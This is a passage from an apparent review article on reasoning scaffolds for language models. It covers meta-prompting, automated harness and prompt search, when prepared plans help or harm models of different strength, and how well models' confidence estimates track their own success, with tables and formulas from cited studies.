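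In *Meta-Prompting*, Suzgun and Kalai (2024) use the term "meta-prompting" for a scaffold in which a single model plays every role. One copy, the conductor, receives the question and fixed instructions, then either gives a final answer or writes a brief for an "expert", such as a mathematician or a poet. The program sends only this brief to a fresh copy of the model. The program then adds the expert's reply to the conductor's history, and the conductor decides what to do next. The instructions recommend finishing within 15 rounds and confirming the answer with two independent experts if possible.

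Suzgun and Kalai tested GPT-4 on eight tasks, with and without an expert that could run Python code. The simplest baseline, standard prompting, gave the model only the question. Zero-shot chain of thought added "Let's think step by step". Multi-persona prompting had the model play several characters within one response, so they shared a single context. Suzgun and Kalai also tried giving the model an expert identity, either generic or written for the question, but on average neither was much better than standard prompting.

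| GPT-4 accuracy (%) | Standard | Chain of thought | Multi-persona | Conductor | Conductor with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkmate in one move | 36.4 | 32.8 | 17.2 | 57.2 | 57.2 |
| Game of 24 | 3.0 | 11.0 | 25.0 | 11.0 | 67.0 |
| Naming geometric shapes | 56.8 | 69.2 | 57.6 | 58.4 | 59.2 |
| Grade-school math in several languages | 84.4 | 85.5 | 85.7 | 85.4 | 84.8 |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 84.0 | 83.2 | 91.6 | 84.8 | 90.0 |
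| Python programming puzzles | 31.1 | 36.3 | 32.5 | 32.7 | 45.8 |
| Writing a sonnet to rule | 62.0 | 71.2 | 73.2 | 77.6 | 79.6 |
| Sorting words | 80.4 | 83.6 | 79.2 | 84.0 | 99.6 |
| Average | 54.8 | 59.1 | 57.7 | 61.4 | 72.9 |

The full system beat standard prompting by an average of 18.1 points according to these scores, although the paper's text gives 17.1. Code execution accounts for 11.5 of those points. Without it, the conductor was only 2.3 points better than chain of thought, which is much simpler. In the game of 24, the conductor without Python solved 11% of puzzles, the same as chain of thought. It did better with Python, which can try every combination of numbers and operations. None of the baselines could run code, so the 18.1-point gain reflects access to Python as well as the way the system organizes its reasoning.

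The chess results are better evidence for the organization itself, because accuracy was 57.2% with or without Python. The conductor typically consulted a chess player for a move and then a chess analyst to check it. This took about three and a half rounds on average, compared with a single response under standard prompting, so some of the gain may come from the extra computation.

The conductor's instructions are the same for every task, but much of what it does depends on what has happened so far. In one game of 24, with the numbers 6, 11, 12 and 13, the first expert proposed a wrong solution, and a second expert noticed the error. The conductor then suggested writing a program. Another expert found a bug in the program, fixed it and ran it, and a mathematician checked the output before the conductor answered. The conductor makes each of these choices after reading the earlier rounds, so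 each has the form π(a | s_t). This makes its checking in-task control, even though the scaffold is in place before the task.

Suzgun and Kalai attribute part of their success to experts not seeing the earlier discussion. A model that rereads its own mistake tends to stick to it, which a fresh copy can't do because it hasn't seen the earlier answer. The checking also makes the system give up more often. Without Python, it reported no solution for 15 of 100 Game of 24 puzzles, compared with 2 under standard prompting. These reports were wrong, since every puzzle had a solution, but they are arguably less harmful than confident wrong answers. A drawback of isolation is that the conductor sometimes left out information that an expert needed. The gains were less consistent with GPT-3.5, which had more trouble with long histories and role-playing.

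### Searching for prompts and scaffolds automatically

People wrote the instructions and stages in all of these systems, but a program can also search for better ones by testing many versions on sample problems. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) describes how this work began with prompts and then expanded to entire programs. GEPA, a prompt optimizer from 2025, has a model reflect on the results of earlier attempts and uses those reflections to guide an evolutionary search over new versions. AFlow, also from 2025, searches over workflows written as code. Researchers in this area usually call a scaffold a "harness", which can include prompts, tools, memory and the code that decides when to call the model.

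In *Meta-Harness*, Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026) used a coding agent, a language model that can read files, run commands and edit programs, to search for better scaffolds. The agent starts with a folder containing the code of every scaffold tried so far, along with its scores and complete records of its attempts. It reads whatever seems relevant, works out why earlier versions failed and writes new ones. The system runs these on sample problems, stores the results in the folder and repeats the process. A typical search tests about 60 scaffolds in 20 rounds. The weights of the model inside the scaffold stay fixed.

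In one search, the first two candidates both did worse than the scaffold they were meant to improve. The agent noticed that both combined a structural fix with the same prompt change. It suspected that the prompt change was the cause, tested the structural fixes separately, and eventually found a safer addition that produced the best version in the run. This kind of meta-reasoning takes place between tasks.

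The detailed records led to better scaffolds. On the text classification problems used for the search, the typical scaffold scored 34.6% when the agent could see only the code and scores of earlier attempts, 34.9% when it also had written summaries, and 50.0% when it had the full records. GEPA's best scaffold scored 40.2% on the same problems, and the best from Meta-Harness scored 56.7%. On separate test problems, the scaffold that Lee and colleagues selected scored 48.6%, 7.7 points better than the best hand-designed alternative.

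Another search produced a scaffold that finds similar solved problems and shows them to the model before it attempts an olympiad question. On 200 new problems, the scaffold raised average accuracy across five models from 34.1% to 38.8%, which was 1.3 points above the 37.5% reached with keyword retrieval. One of the five models had been used to select the scaffold, although the paper describes all five as held out. Lee and colleagues also searched for a scaffold for a benchmark of work in a computer terminal, but they searched and tested on the same 89 tasks. Its score of 76.4% therefore shows how well a scaffold can fit those tasks and gives little indication of how it would do on others.

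This problem is common, because a search that tries many versions will favor some that were merely lucky. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) cites a study by Hu and Tang in which the final score on the 16 problems used for selection was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on new problems. The gap was far smaller with 256 selection problems. Hu and Tang found that the validation scores of GEPA and another prompt optimizer, MIPROv2, also overstated accuracy on new problems. *SoL-Pi* (2026), which searches for scaffolds that use fewer tokens, therefore keeps its final test problems out of the search.

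Ursekar and colleagues built their benchmark to enforce this separation. An optimizing model receives a simple scaffold, a limited number of test runs and no access to the final test. Its score is the share of the remaining errors that the improved scaffold removes:

g = (new accuracy − old accuracy) / (1 − old accuracy)

Claude Opus 5 achieved the best result, a g of 0.63, on questions about a collection of office documents. The original scaffold scored 34% on these questions, so the new one scored about 76%. On terminal tasks the best g was 0.29, and one of the five optimizing models made no measurable improvement. For most submitted scaffolds, the final test score was lower than the best validation score seen during the search.

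Ursekar and colleagues also found that optimizers which spent more of their actions reading evaluation output tended to achieve smaller gains. This may not contradict the result from Meta-Harness, because Lee and colleagues changed what the agent could see and measured the effect, while Ursekar and colleagues only observed what different models read. The optimizers in the Ursekar study also had a summary of each case, which may have been enough to find most faults.

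A better scaffold can make a model more reliable without enabling it to solve many new problems. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2026) tested this by running each scaffold many times on the same problems. On questions about criminal charges, a scaffold found by search let a model with 20 billion parameters beat one with 120 billion by 16 points on a single attempt. But with 64 attempts, the large model solved 60% of the problems at least once and the small one 56%. The small model had already reached 53% with its original scaffold, so most of the improvement came from problems it could sometimes solve before. On the hard questions in another test, no scaffold found by search let the smaller model beat the larger one at any number of attempts.

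More reliable success is still valuable if a user needs only one answer. In an example from *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (2026), a small model started at 75% accuracy, compared with 97.3% for a large one. With an improved scaffold, it matched the large model at 8% of the cost. The gains depend on the task. *MemoHarness* (2026) reports that searched scaffolds helped most on long tasks with many steps and made no difference on tests such as HumanEvalFix, where the model was already close to the maximum score. A reasoning model that plans well by itself may also gain less from a prepared plan.

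Testing takes a lot of computation because each candidate has to run on many problems. *HarnessFlow* (2026) therefore treats the search as a tree, where each node is a complete scaffold and each branch is a change to its code. An explicit rule decides which nodes get more of the limited test budget. The trade-off is the same as in metareasoning about a single problem, except that each computation is an entire run of the scaffold.

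### What a prepared plan cannot anticipate

A search uses failures on earlier problems to produce a scaffold, which is usually fixed by the time the next problem arrives. The scaffold can still respond to new information if its designer or the search has included steps for handling it. For example, the template for quadratic equations has instructions for each possible sign of the discriminant, which is unknown until the model calculates it.

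Kim and colleagues describe a more substantial case from HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers require combining facts from several documents. One question was about the producer of the film *Blow Out*. The original scaffold searched once, then repeated nearly the same search, and never found the right page in 128 attempts. The improved scaffold used its second search to look up a name from the first results. It found the page in 125 of 128 attempts and answered correctly in 122. The rule "search for the name you have just found" was fixed in advance, but the name came from the search results.

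Rules like this cover only the kinds of discovery that someone anticipated. In the counting problem about multiples of 12, the plan had no step for checking its formula, such as trying a small case, and no instruction for what to do if the result disagreed. Listing the numbers up to 12 would have exposed the mistake, since five numbers qualify (3, 4, 6, 8 and 9) but the formula gives 6.

SMART's training results suggest how much a second choice of method might help. Gemma solved 55.6% of GSM8K problems with its first choice. It solved 67.5% when a checker with access to the answers identified its failed attempts and it could choose again. Some of that improvement comes from having another attempt, but the second choice could also use the information that the first attempt had failed, which can't be known before the task. A checker with the answers isn't available in ordinary use.

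## Which models a prepared plan helps and which it harms

The same instructions can raise one model's accuracy and lower another's. In some studies the stronger models gain most from a scaffold, and in others the scaffold harms them. Much of this disagreement comes from differences in the scaffolds' instructions, how much room the task leaves for improvement, and how weak the "weak" models are.

### How models begin a problem

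One way to design a scaffold is to find out what successful reasoning looks like and instruct models to imitate it. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Li, Kargupta and colleagues, 2025) lists 28 elements of reasoning drawn from cognitive science, such as checking a step, working backwards from a goal and judging one's own knowledge. The study covers 192,212 traces from 18 models working with text, sound or images. For comparison, it also includes 1,346 traces from 236 people who thought aloud while solving problems from a set of 30. GPT-4.1 rated each element as absent, partly present or present in each trace and marked where it appeared.

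The models used nearly every element that people used, but in a different pattern. Model traces most often began with forward chaining, or reasoning step by step from known facts towards an answer. It came first in 36% of traces on problems with a fixed procedure and in 45% of traces on problems that call for a diagnosis and a remedy. On both types, the pattern that best predicted a correct answer began with picking out the relevant facts and constraints. Models therefore often start building a solution before they have worked out what the problem is. On story problems, however, successful people and successful models both began with forward chaining, presumably because the story already states most of what matters.

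Models also checked their work less when a problem had no definite answer. In model traces, the average rating for checking individual steps was 0.76 points lower on case analyses than on story problems, on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with only 0.16 points lower in human traces. Li and colleagues think this fits how developers train reasoning models, largely on problems whose answers a program can verify.

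### From successful traces to instructions

To turn these patterns into guidance, Li and colleagues represented each trace as a graph. The nodes are elements, and the links record which passage follows, contains or coincides with which. They measured how strongly an element e goes together with a correct answer by normalized pointwise mutual information:

NPMI = log[ P(e, correct) / (P(e) · P(correct)) ] / −log P(e, correct)

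P is the share of traces. The value is 0 if the element and correctness are unrelated, and positive if they occur together more often than expected by chance.

For each type of problem, they started with the highest-scoring element among those that open correct traces, then repeatedly followed the highest-scoring link to a new element until they had seven. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote each sequence as instructions, ranging from 344 words for story problems to 1,215 for dilemmas. The dilemma instructions have the model first isolate the conflicting values, the people affected and the hard constraints, then generate alternatives and choose a way to resolve the conflict. Finally, the model examines the decisive details while checking that its argument is consistent. The instructions depend only on the type of problem, so following them is pre-task planning.

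The test used 15 open models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Each attempted 50 problems of each of 11 types. The model had originally solved half of them and failed the other half, so the test could show harm as well as benefit. The table groups the models by their accuracy without guidance.

| Change in accuracy (percentage points) | All types | Well-structured | Ill-structured | Dilemmas only |
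|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five weakest models | −3.6 | −2.7 | +0.8 | +3.2 |
| Five middle models | +1.0 | +4.7 | +2.7 | +8.0 |
| Five strongest models | +5.3 | +5.9 | +9.7 | +18.8 |

The ill-structured problems were case analyses, design problems and dilemmas. The strongest models gained 9.7 points, mostly from the dilemmas, and only 2.0 points on design problems. The weakest models lost accuracy overall, and DeepScaleR-1.5B lost the most, at 13.1 points.

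The averages hide large differences between models. Olmo-3-32B-Think, which is in the middle group, had the biggest overall gain, at 9.1 points. DeepHermes-3, the least accurate model, gained 21.3 points on ill-structured problems and lost 22.7 on well-structured ones. A model's general accuracy is therefore only a rough guide to whether the instructions will help it.

The result for dilemmas is also the hardest to interpret. Dilemmas have no correct answer, so GPT-4.1 compared each response with one from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had also written the guidance. Guided responses may have scored better partly because they resembled Claude's. The choice of test problems probably also makes the benefit look larger than it would be in ordinary use. Qwen3-32B solved 80% of the text problems in the full collection but had originally failed half of its test problems, which left much more room for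 improvement.

### A rule-heavy prompt on three OpenAI models

Khan (2025), in *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*, found nearly the opposite relation between a model's strength and the value of a scaffold. Khan's prompt casts the model as a "pure mathematical reasoning engine" and tells it to use only the numbers and relationships in the problem, avoid outside common sense, show every calculation and label its final answer. Khan compared this prompt with the bare question and a plain chain-of-thought prompt on the grade-school math problems of GSM8K.

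| Accuracy on GSM8K | GPT-4o mini, 100 problems | GPT-4o, 100 problems | GPT-5, 100 problems | GPT-5, 1,317 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare question | 86% | 88% | 97% | 94.00% |
| Chain of thought | 91% | 93% | 99% | 96.36% |
| Rules | 93% | 97% | 97% | 94.00% |

Khan calls the reversal between GPT-4o and GPT-5 the "prompting inversion". In one problem, a host needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest because a quarter of guests don't come. With the plain prompt, GPT-4o subtracted the absent guests and then multiplied by 0.75 again. The rules prevented this by making the model use only the stated relationship. GPT-5 sometimes applied the same rules too literally. In a problem about lemonade sold on Tuesday "at the same price" as on Monday, it said it could not determine the total because the phrase might refer to the whole day's takings.

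The evidence that the rules help GPT-4o is weak. They beat chain of thought by four problems in 100, which could easily be chance, and one of the cases Khan lists as a failure of the plain prompt ends in the correct answer. The evidence that the rules harm GPT-5 is stronger. On the full set, it made 79 errors with the rules and 48 with chain of thought. But it also made 79 errors with the bare question, so the rules only cancelled the benefit of asking for steps. The explanation that GPT-5 was too literal rests on only three errors. Khan tested only one set of rules, with one run per problem, on a benchmark where GPT-5 was already close to the maximum score.

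*Geist in the Machine* (2026), a study of AI tutoring, found a similar reversal. About 300 lines of detailed instruction, tuned for a weak model, improved that model's tutoring but made stronger models tutor worse. The experiment changed several prompts at once, so it can't show which of them made the stronger models worse.

### Four scaffolds for a pricing problem

These studies compare models of different strength, but a model's training may matter more than its strength. In *Scaffolding the Strategist*, Singh (2026) compared GPT-4.1-mini, a standard model, with GPT-5-mini, a reasoning model, on eight questions from Hotelling's model of competition, in which two firms choose their locations and then their prices. A good location depends on the prices that will follow, so the solver has to work backwards from the prices. Without a scaffold, the two language models scored almost the same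 on average, 6.25 and 6.55 out of 10.

Singh gave the models each question in three wordings, either with no scaffold or with one of four scaffolds, and ran every combination three times. GPT-5.2 scored the 720 responses.

| Change in average score (0–10 scale) | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Commit to a framework before solving | +0.21 | −0.63 |
| Find and resolve contradictions | −0.27 | −0.76 |
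| State principles, then predict, then decide | −0.40 | +0.31 |
| Argue against the conclusion, then defend or revise it | −0.57 | −1.47 |

According to Singh, a scaffold helps when it provides something the model lacks and hurts when it duplicates something the model already does. On this account, GPT-5-mini already settles on a framework while reasoning, so telling it to commit to one interferes. Dividing the work into three phases organizes its reasoning without repeating it. GPT-4.1-mini benefits from being told to commit to a framework but can't make use of the phases.

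The difference between the models is fairly consistent, appearing on seven of the eight questions for each of these two scaffolds. The explanation is less certain, because committing to a framework and stating principles are similar requests, and the results are the only evidence that one duplicates GPT-5-mini's reasoning while the other organizes it. One exception is a question about identifying a cost structure from data, where committing to a framework raised GPT-5-mini's score from 4.22 to 5.16. GPT-5-mini's reasoning on that question was often better than its conclusions.

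Singh also reports that the three phases closed the gap between naming the right principle and applying it, but this was partly because GPT-5-mini named the principle correctly less often. Out of 27 responses to the three questions that tested this, the number that named the principle correctly fell from 10 to 7, while the number that applied it correctly rose from 5 to 7.

### Written procedures for the agents of 2026

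Many scaffolds for newer models are "skills", written procedures that an agent can consult during a task. They often contain information about the task as well as advice on how to think. *SkillsBench* (2026) tested 18 combinations of model and software on 87 tasks, with and without skills that people had selected. The skills raised the success rate of every combination, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points, with an average gain of 16.6. Short procedures worked better than exhaustive documentation.

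*SoK* (2026), which reviews an earlier version of the benchmark, reports that skills still lowered performance on 16 of 84 tasks. The largest loss was 39.3 points, on a task where the skill gave conflicting guidance and the model already did well on tasks of that kind.

*A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale* (2026) also found gains in every model it tested, from 5.5 to 22 points, including recent ones such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Smaller models in the GPT, Claude and Gemini families gained more than larger ones. Kimi K2.6 improved by only 7.1 points because it used its own approach instead of the skill. Most of the improvement was in following instructions. A skill often specifies one of several acceptable ways to do a task, and even a capable model can't infer which one its user prefers.

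Coding agents provide a closer test of planning itself. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, examined 21,120 attempts to fix problems in real software by agents built on GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small. The standard plan has four phases: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, patch it and validate the patch. The researchers removed, added or reordered phases and scored how closely each agent followed its plan:

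compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)

Coverage is the share of planned phases the agent carries out, and order is the share it starts in the right sequence. Fidelity is the number of planned phases divided by the total number of phases, including any the agent adds. An agent that finds the code, patches it and submits has a coverage of 1/2, an order score of 1/2 and a fidelity of 1, so its compliance is about 0.63.

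Agents solved more problems with the standard plan than with no plan, but a poor plan was worse than none. Even adding phases based on good practice, such as running the existing tests before starting, could lower success if they didn't match the model's usual way of working. Removing a phase reduced success even for agents that usually skipped it, so the plan must influence more than the actions it lists.

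### Why the results differ

The most common explanation for harm to reasoning models is that the prompt asks for something they already do. *Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) found that, with moderate randomness in its sampling, Grok-4.1 scored 5.2 to 7.7 points higher when given only the question than when told to solve it step by step. The paper attributes this to a conflict between the model's own reasoning and the required format. But in Khan's study, GPT-5 gained 2.36 points from much the same instruction, so asking a model for something it already does is not always harmful.

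Guidance can repeat what a model already does or conflict with it, and an experiment on older, smaller models helps to separate the two effects. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested Mathstral, a 7-billion-parameter model trained for mathematics, on GSM8K. Mathstral scored 83.8% with the question alone, but no more than 74.2% after reading worked examples written by people. With examples it had written itself, it scored up to 83.6%, or up to 85.5% if it had written them after the prompt "Let's think step by step". Adding that phrase to the question alone raised its score to 86.1%. Both kinds of example showed Mathstral how to reason in steps, which it already did, but only the human ones imposed a foreign style. The mismatch in style caused most of the harm here, and the redundant guidance caused little. Llama-3.1-8B,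 which sometimes gave an answer before reasoning, improved from 67.3% to 81.4% with the same short phrase.

Mismatch is also consistent with the results from coding agents. *DCAS* (2026) argues that a model trained within one scaffold learns that scaffold's planning conventions and then does worse in another, even when both use the same basic cycle of acting and observing. This would explain why models of similar ability can respond differently. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a prompt that asked models to consider which states they could reach and which intermediate states they had to pass through. On formal planning problems that depend on these questions, the prompt improved most of the Qwen models tested over ordinary chain of thought, but it lowered the accuracy of all three Gemma 4 models. It raised the accuracy of the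 smaller of two Granite models by 7.2 points and lowered that of the larger by 2.3.

Over-literal obedience is one form of conflict, because the model follows a rule against its own better reading of the question. It can only affect models that follow the rule, which Kimi K2.6 and some of the coding agents often didn't do. It also depends on how the rule is worded. Khan's prompt prohibits common sense, which GSM8K problems require, whereas the guidance for dilemmas tells the model to reconsider if its first approach fails. A strong model could plausibly do worse with Khan's prompt and better with the dilemma guidance.

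Weak models can fail for a different reason: they lack the capacity to follow a plan and solve the problem at the same time. Li and colleagues give this explanation for the losses in their weakest group. In *LEVANTE-bench* (2026), step-by-step instructions lowered the accuracy of models with under 2 billion parameters by 7.6 to 23.5 points on three tests with pictures. The models also produced more answers that the scoring program couldn't read, so following the format may have been part of the difficulty.

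A small model can learn to follow a scaffold, however. Yaron, Bystritsky and Yaron (2025), in *Humains-Junior*, used a short procedure in which the model compares a document with what it already knows and looks for gaps before answering. The procedure alone had no significant effect on Phi-3.5-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model, and training the model to carry it out added little by itself. Together, they raised its accuracy from 55% to 72.7%. The training conversations came from other kinds of work, such as customer support, so the model probably learned the procedure more than the facts. With the procedure, GPT-4o improved by about 7 points on 100 questions without training. The researchers work for the company that makes the trained model, and they scored it with a panel of three other models.

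Model capacity also helps to reconcile Li and colleagues' findings with Khan's. Khan's weakest model, GPT-4o mini, already solved 86% of the problems and had only four short rules to follow. Li and colleagues' weakest models solved under half of a varied set of problems, and their instructions were hundreds of words long. A scaffold may therefore be too demanding for very weak models, useful for those that can follow it but still make the errors it prevents, and unnecessary for models that no longer make them. How capable a model must be before it no longer needs the scaffold depends on the task. GPT-5 had almost nothing left to gain on grade-school arithmetic, but a much weaker Qwen model could still do better on dilemmas.

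### How far models plan internally

A prepared plan might also be redundant because the model has already formed one without writing it down. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, looked for such plans in Qwen-3 models. They counted an internal representation as a plan only if it causes the model to produce a particular later word or idea and also shapes the words leading up to it. It isn't enough that a researcher can predict the later word from the model's internal activity, because the model may not be using that information.

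In one test, a model had to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". To write "an" instead of "a", it must plan the word "accountant" before writing the article. Hanna and Ameisen found internal features that represented the planned word. Switching them off made the correct "an" less likely, and amplifying them fivefold made it more likely in cases where the model had failed. Of the five models examined this way, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, chose "an" reliably.

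Longer plans were rare. The larger models completed a rhyming couplet correctly more than half the time and often identified a rhyme in advance, but they seldom built the line toward that rhyme. Lindsey and colleagues had earlier found such planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where a representation of "rabbit" shaped the line ending in that word.

There is even weaker evidence that models plan a whole solution in advance. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) found that a model's early internal activity can predict its final answer on simple tasks, but on tasks that combine several operations, the prediction was close to random until the last one or two steps of reasoning. Training may help models plan further ahead. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026) reports that models can learn to carry out plans internally if their training includes problems with few steps alongside harder ones.

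A written plan for a long problem is therefore unlikely to duplicate a complete plan the model already has. It is more likely to conflict with habits from training that take effect as the model writes, such as when it checks a result or which phase it skips. These habits are visible in the reasoning trace, so a researcher can compare them with a plan before giving it to the model.

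## How well models judge their own reasoning

A model that chooses a method in advance needs to predict what it can do, and a controller that can stop a reasoning trace needs to estimate whether the current answer is correct. Many systems get these estimates from the model itself, either by prompting it to state its confidence or by reading its internal activity. Researchers have measured how accurate these estimates are before, during and after a task.

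### Calibration, discrimination and efficiency

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate, so that it is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, researchers sort answers into groups by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. A perfectly calibrated model has an ECE of zero.

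Discrimination is the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Random confidence scores give about 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

Suppose two models each answer ten questions and get eight right. The first reports 80% confidence every time. The second reports 100% for five answers, all of them right, and 60% for the other five, of which three are right. Both models have an ECE of zero, but their AUROCs differ. Each model has 16 pairs of a right answer and a wrong one, and a tie in confidence counts as half. Every pair is a tie for the first model, so its AUROC is 0.5. For the second, the right answer has higher confidence in ten pairs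 and ties in six, so its AUROC is 13/16, or 0.81. A controller could find both of the second model's errors by rechecking the five answers with 60% confidence, but it would have to recheck all ten of the first model's answers to be sure of finding both errors.

Poor calibration is easier to repair than poor discrimination. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, imagine someone who reports 100% confidence in every right answer and 99% in every wrong one. This person is badly overconfident, but anyone who knows the pattern can identify every error. If a model always reports 80%, rescaling its confidence cannot separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

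AUROC also depends on how well the model does the task itself. A model that can barely tell two options apart has little information for judging its own choice. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate sensitivity from bias, corrects for this. Suppose a model must decide whether someone has deleted a "the" from a sentence. It reports a deletion in 84% of the sentences that have one and in 16% of those that don't. Its sensitivity is

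d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate) = z(0.84) − z(0.16) ≈ 1 − (−1) = 2

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer, who uses all the available information when rating confidence, would need in order to produce the model's ratings. If meta-d′ is 1.5, the ratio meta-d′/d′ is 0.75, and the model's ratings are less informative than they could be. Psychologists call this ratio metacognitive efficiency.

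The ratio requires a choice between two alternatives. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, argues that it has no clear meaning for open-ended questions, where the model simply writes an answer. Researchers can force a ratio out of such data by treating "right" and "wrong" as the two alternatives, but then both halves of it come from the same table of confidence and correctness, which keeps it close to 1. Cacioli instead divides the information that confidence gives about correctness by the total uncertainty about correctness:

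efficiency = I(correct; confidence) / H(correct)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, and I is the reduction in entropy from knowing the model's confidence. In the example with ten questions, the first model scores 0. The second scores 0.33, so its confidence removes a third of the uncertainty about which answers are right.

### Predicting success before starting

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked Llama, GPT and Claude models how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 short Python tasks, then had them attempt the tasks separately. They switched off hidden reasoning, because a reasoning model could otherwise have solved the task before making its prediction. Every model was overconfident, but most were better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would solve from tasks they would fail. Newer and larger models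 were generally no better at making this distinction, except in the Claude family.

A second experiment tested whether models judge their abilities better with experience. Each model received nine job offers in a row and could accept or decline each one, earning $1 for a success and losing $1 for a failure. The researchers chose tasks that the model had an even chance of solving, and the model could see its earlier attempts and results. Most models became only slightly better at telling which tasks they could solve, and several small ones became worse. At the end, every model still predicted a success rate above 50%.

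Some models earned more. By the fifth offer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting about half of the jobs, which is the ideal rate, and its profit rose. It had become more cautious in general but no better at telling which jobs to decline. Nine tasks is not much experience, but a person who had failed half of them would probably have lowered their expectations further.

### Estimates during the work

Barkan and colleagues gave ten models 499 software repair tasks and asked them to re-estimate their chance of success after every tool call, such as opening a file or running a test. Only four models showed significantly better discrimination after the work than after the first step, although the researchers had expected predictions to improve once a model had started working. The Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked. At first their confidence rose fastest on the tasks they would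 solve, which helped discrimination, but it later caught up on the tasks they would fail. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared all three stages on the same 100 harder repair tasks, using models from late 2025. A second copy of each model estimated the first copy's chance of success. Before the work it could read only the code, during the work it read the record so far, and afterwards it reviewed the finished patch.

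| AUROC | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| A quarter of the way through | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Halfway | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Three quarters of the way through | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Afterwards, ordinary review | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Afterwards, told to look for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

All of these figures are low. A difficulty check that just reached the 74% threshold in the earlier worked example would have an AUROC of 0.74. They are also uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.2-Codex before the work runs from 0.50 to 0.75, so most differences in the table could be chance. None of the three models clearly benefited from seeing the finished patch.

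Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a model reviewing a patch becomes more confident when the patch looks plausible. In one task, a copy of the model that had read only the code estimated a 45% chance of success, because the solver might not know the exact name of a browser setting. The reviewer, which had seen a tidy patch, estimated 82%, but the patch failed. On average, reviewers using GPT-5.2-Codex predicted 73% success when the true rate was 35%.

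Confidence also fell during the work, but it fell on both successful and failed attempts. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate dropped from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, and the drop was slightly larger on tasks the model solved. A controller that stopped the work at low confidence would have ended many successful attempts. The Sonnet models in the earlier study became more confident as they worked, possibly because they were judging their own work in progress, while Kaddour and colleagues had a fresh copy of the model read the record. The two studies also used different models and tasks.

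Telling the reviewer to look for bugs reduced overconfidence. For GPT-5.2-Codex, it lowered confidence by about the same amount on good and bad patches, so it did not help distinguish them, and rescaling the original estimates gave much better calibration. For Claude Opus 4.5, confidence fell by 16 points on bad patches and 8 on good ones. This would make it better at distinguishing good patches from bad ones, but the difference was not statistically significant.

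### Tracking the length of a trace

Models can misjudge their progress, even though it should be easier to judge than success because they can refer to the text they have written. In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) gave DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, a token budget with each competition mathematics problem. The model often far exceeded the budget without a proportionate gain in accuracy. They concluded that it can't monitor the length of its reasoning and that its developers never trained it to.

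The experiment doesn't quite support the first conclusion. A model could detect that it was over budget and continue anyway, which would be a failure of control rather than monitoring. Other behavior does suggest weak monitoring. DeepSeek-R1 expressed confidence in a result and then examined it again, occasionally repeating itself word for word.

Training can at least teach a model to keep to a length limit. *L1* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2025) did this with reinforcement learning, rewarding the model both for correct answers and for keeping to a length stated in the prompt. When Marjanović and colleagues tried something similar on arithmetic puzzles, their models also followed the limit more closely but were less accurate than a model trained without one.

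Some models contain a progress signal, which Eisenstadt, Zimerman and Wolf (2025) extracted from the models' internal activity in *Overclocking LLM Reasoning*. According to the survey by Liu and colleagues, the signal appeared in two distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, which are smaller models trained on its output, and gave their relative position in the reasoning. When Eisenstadt and colleagues altered the signal, the models wrote shorter traces, in some cases using as few as a sixth of the tokens to reach the same correct answer.

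Liu and colleagues think the distilled models may differ fundamentally from the original DeepSeek-R1. A simpler explanation is that the two experiments measured different abilities. Estimating that a solution is about two-thirds finished doesn't require counting the 6,000 tokens it has used. DeepSeek-R1 could therefore have the same internal signal of progress as the distilled models and still overrun a numerical budget.

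### Confidence in a finished answer

Models judge short answers better than long pieces of work. Servajean and Servajean asked GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 to decide, in three separate tasks, whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether it was missing a "the". Each task used at least 10,000 sentences, and the models rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5. The ratio of meta-d′ to d′ ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90, which means the ratings reflected much but not all of the available information.

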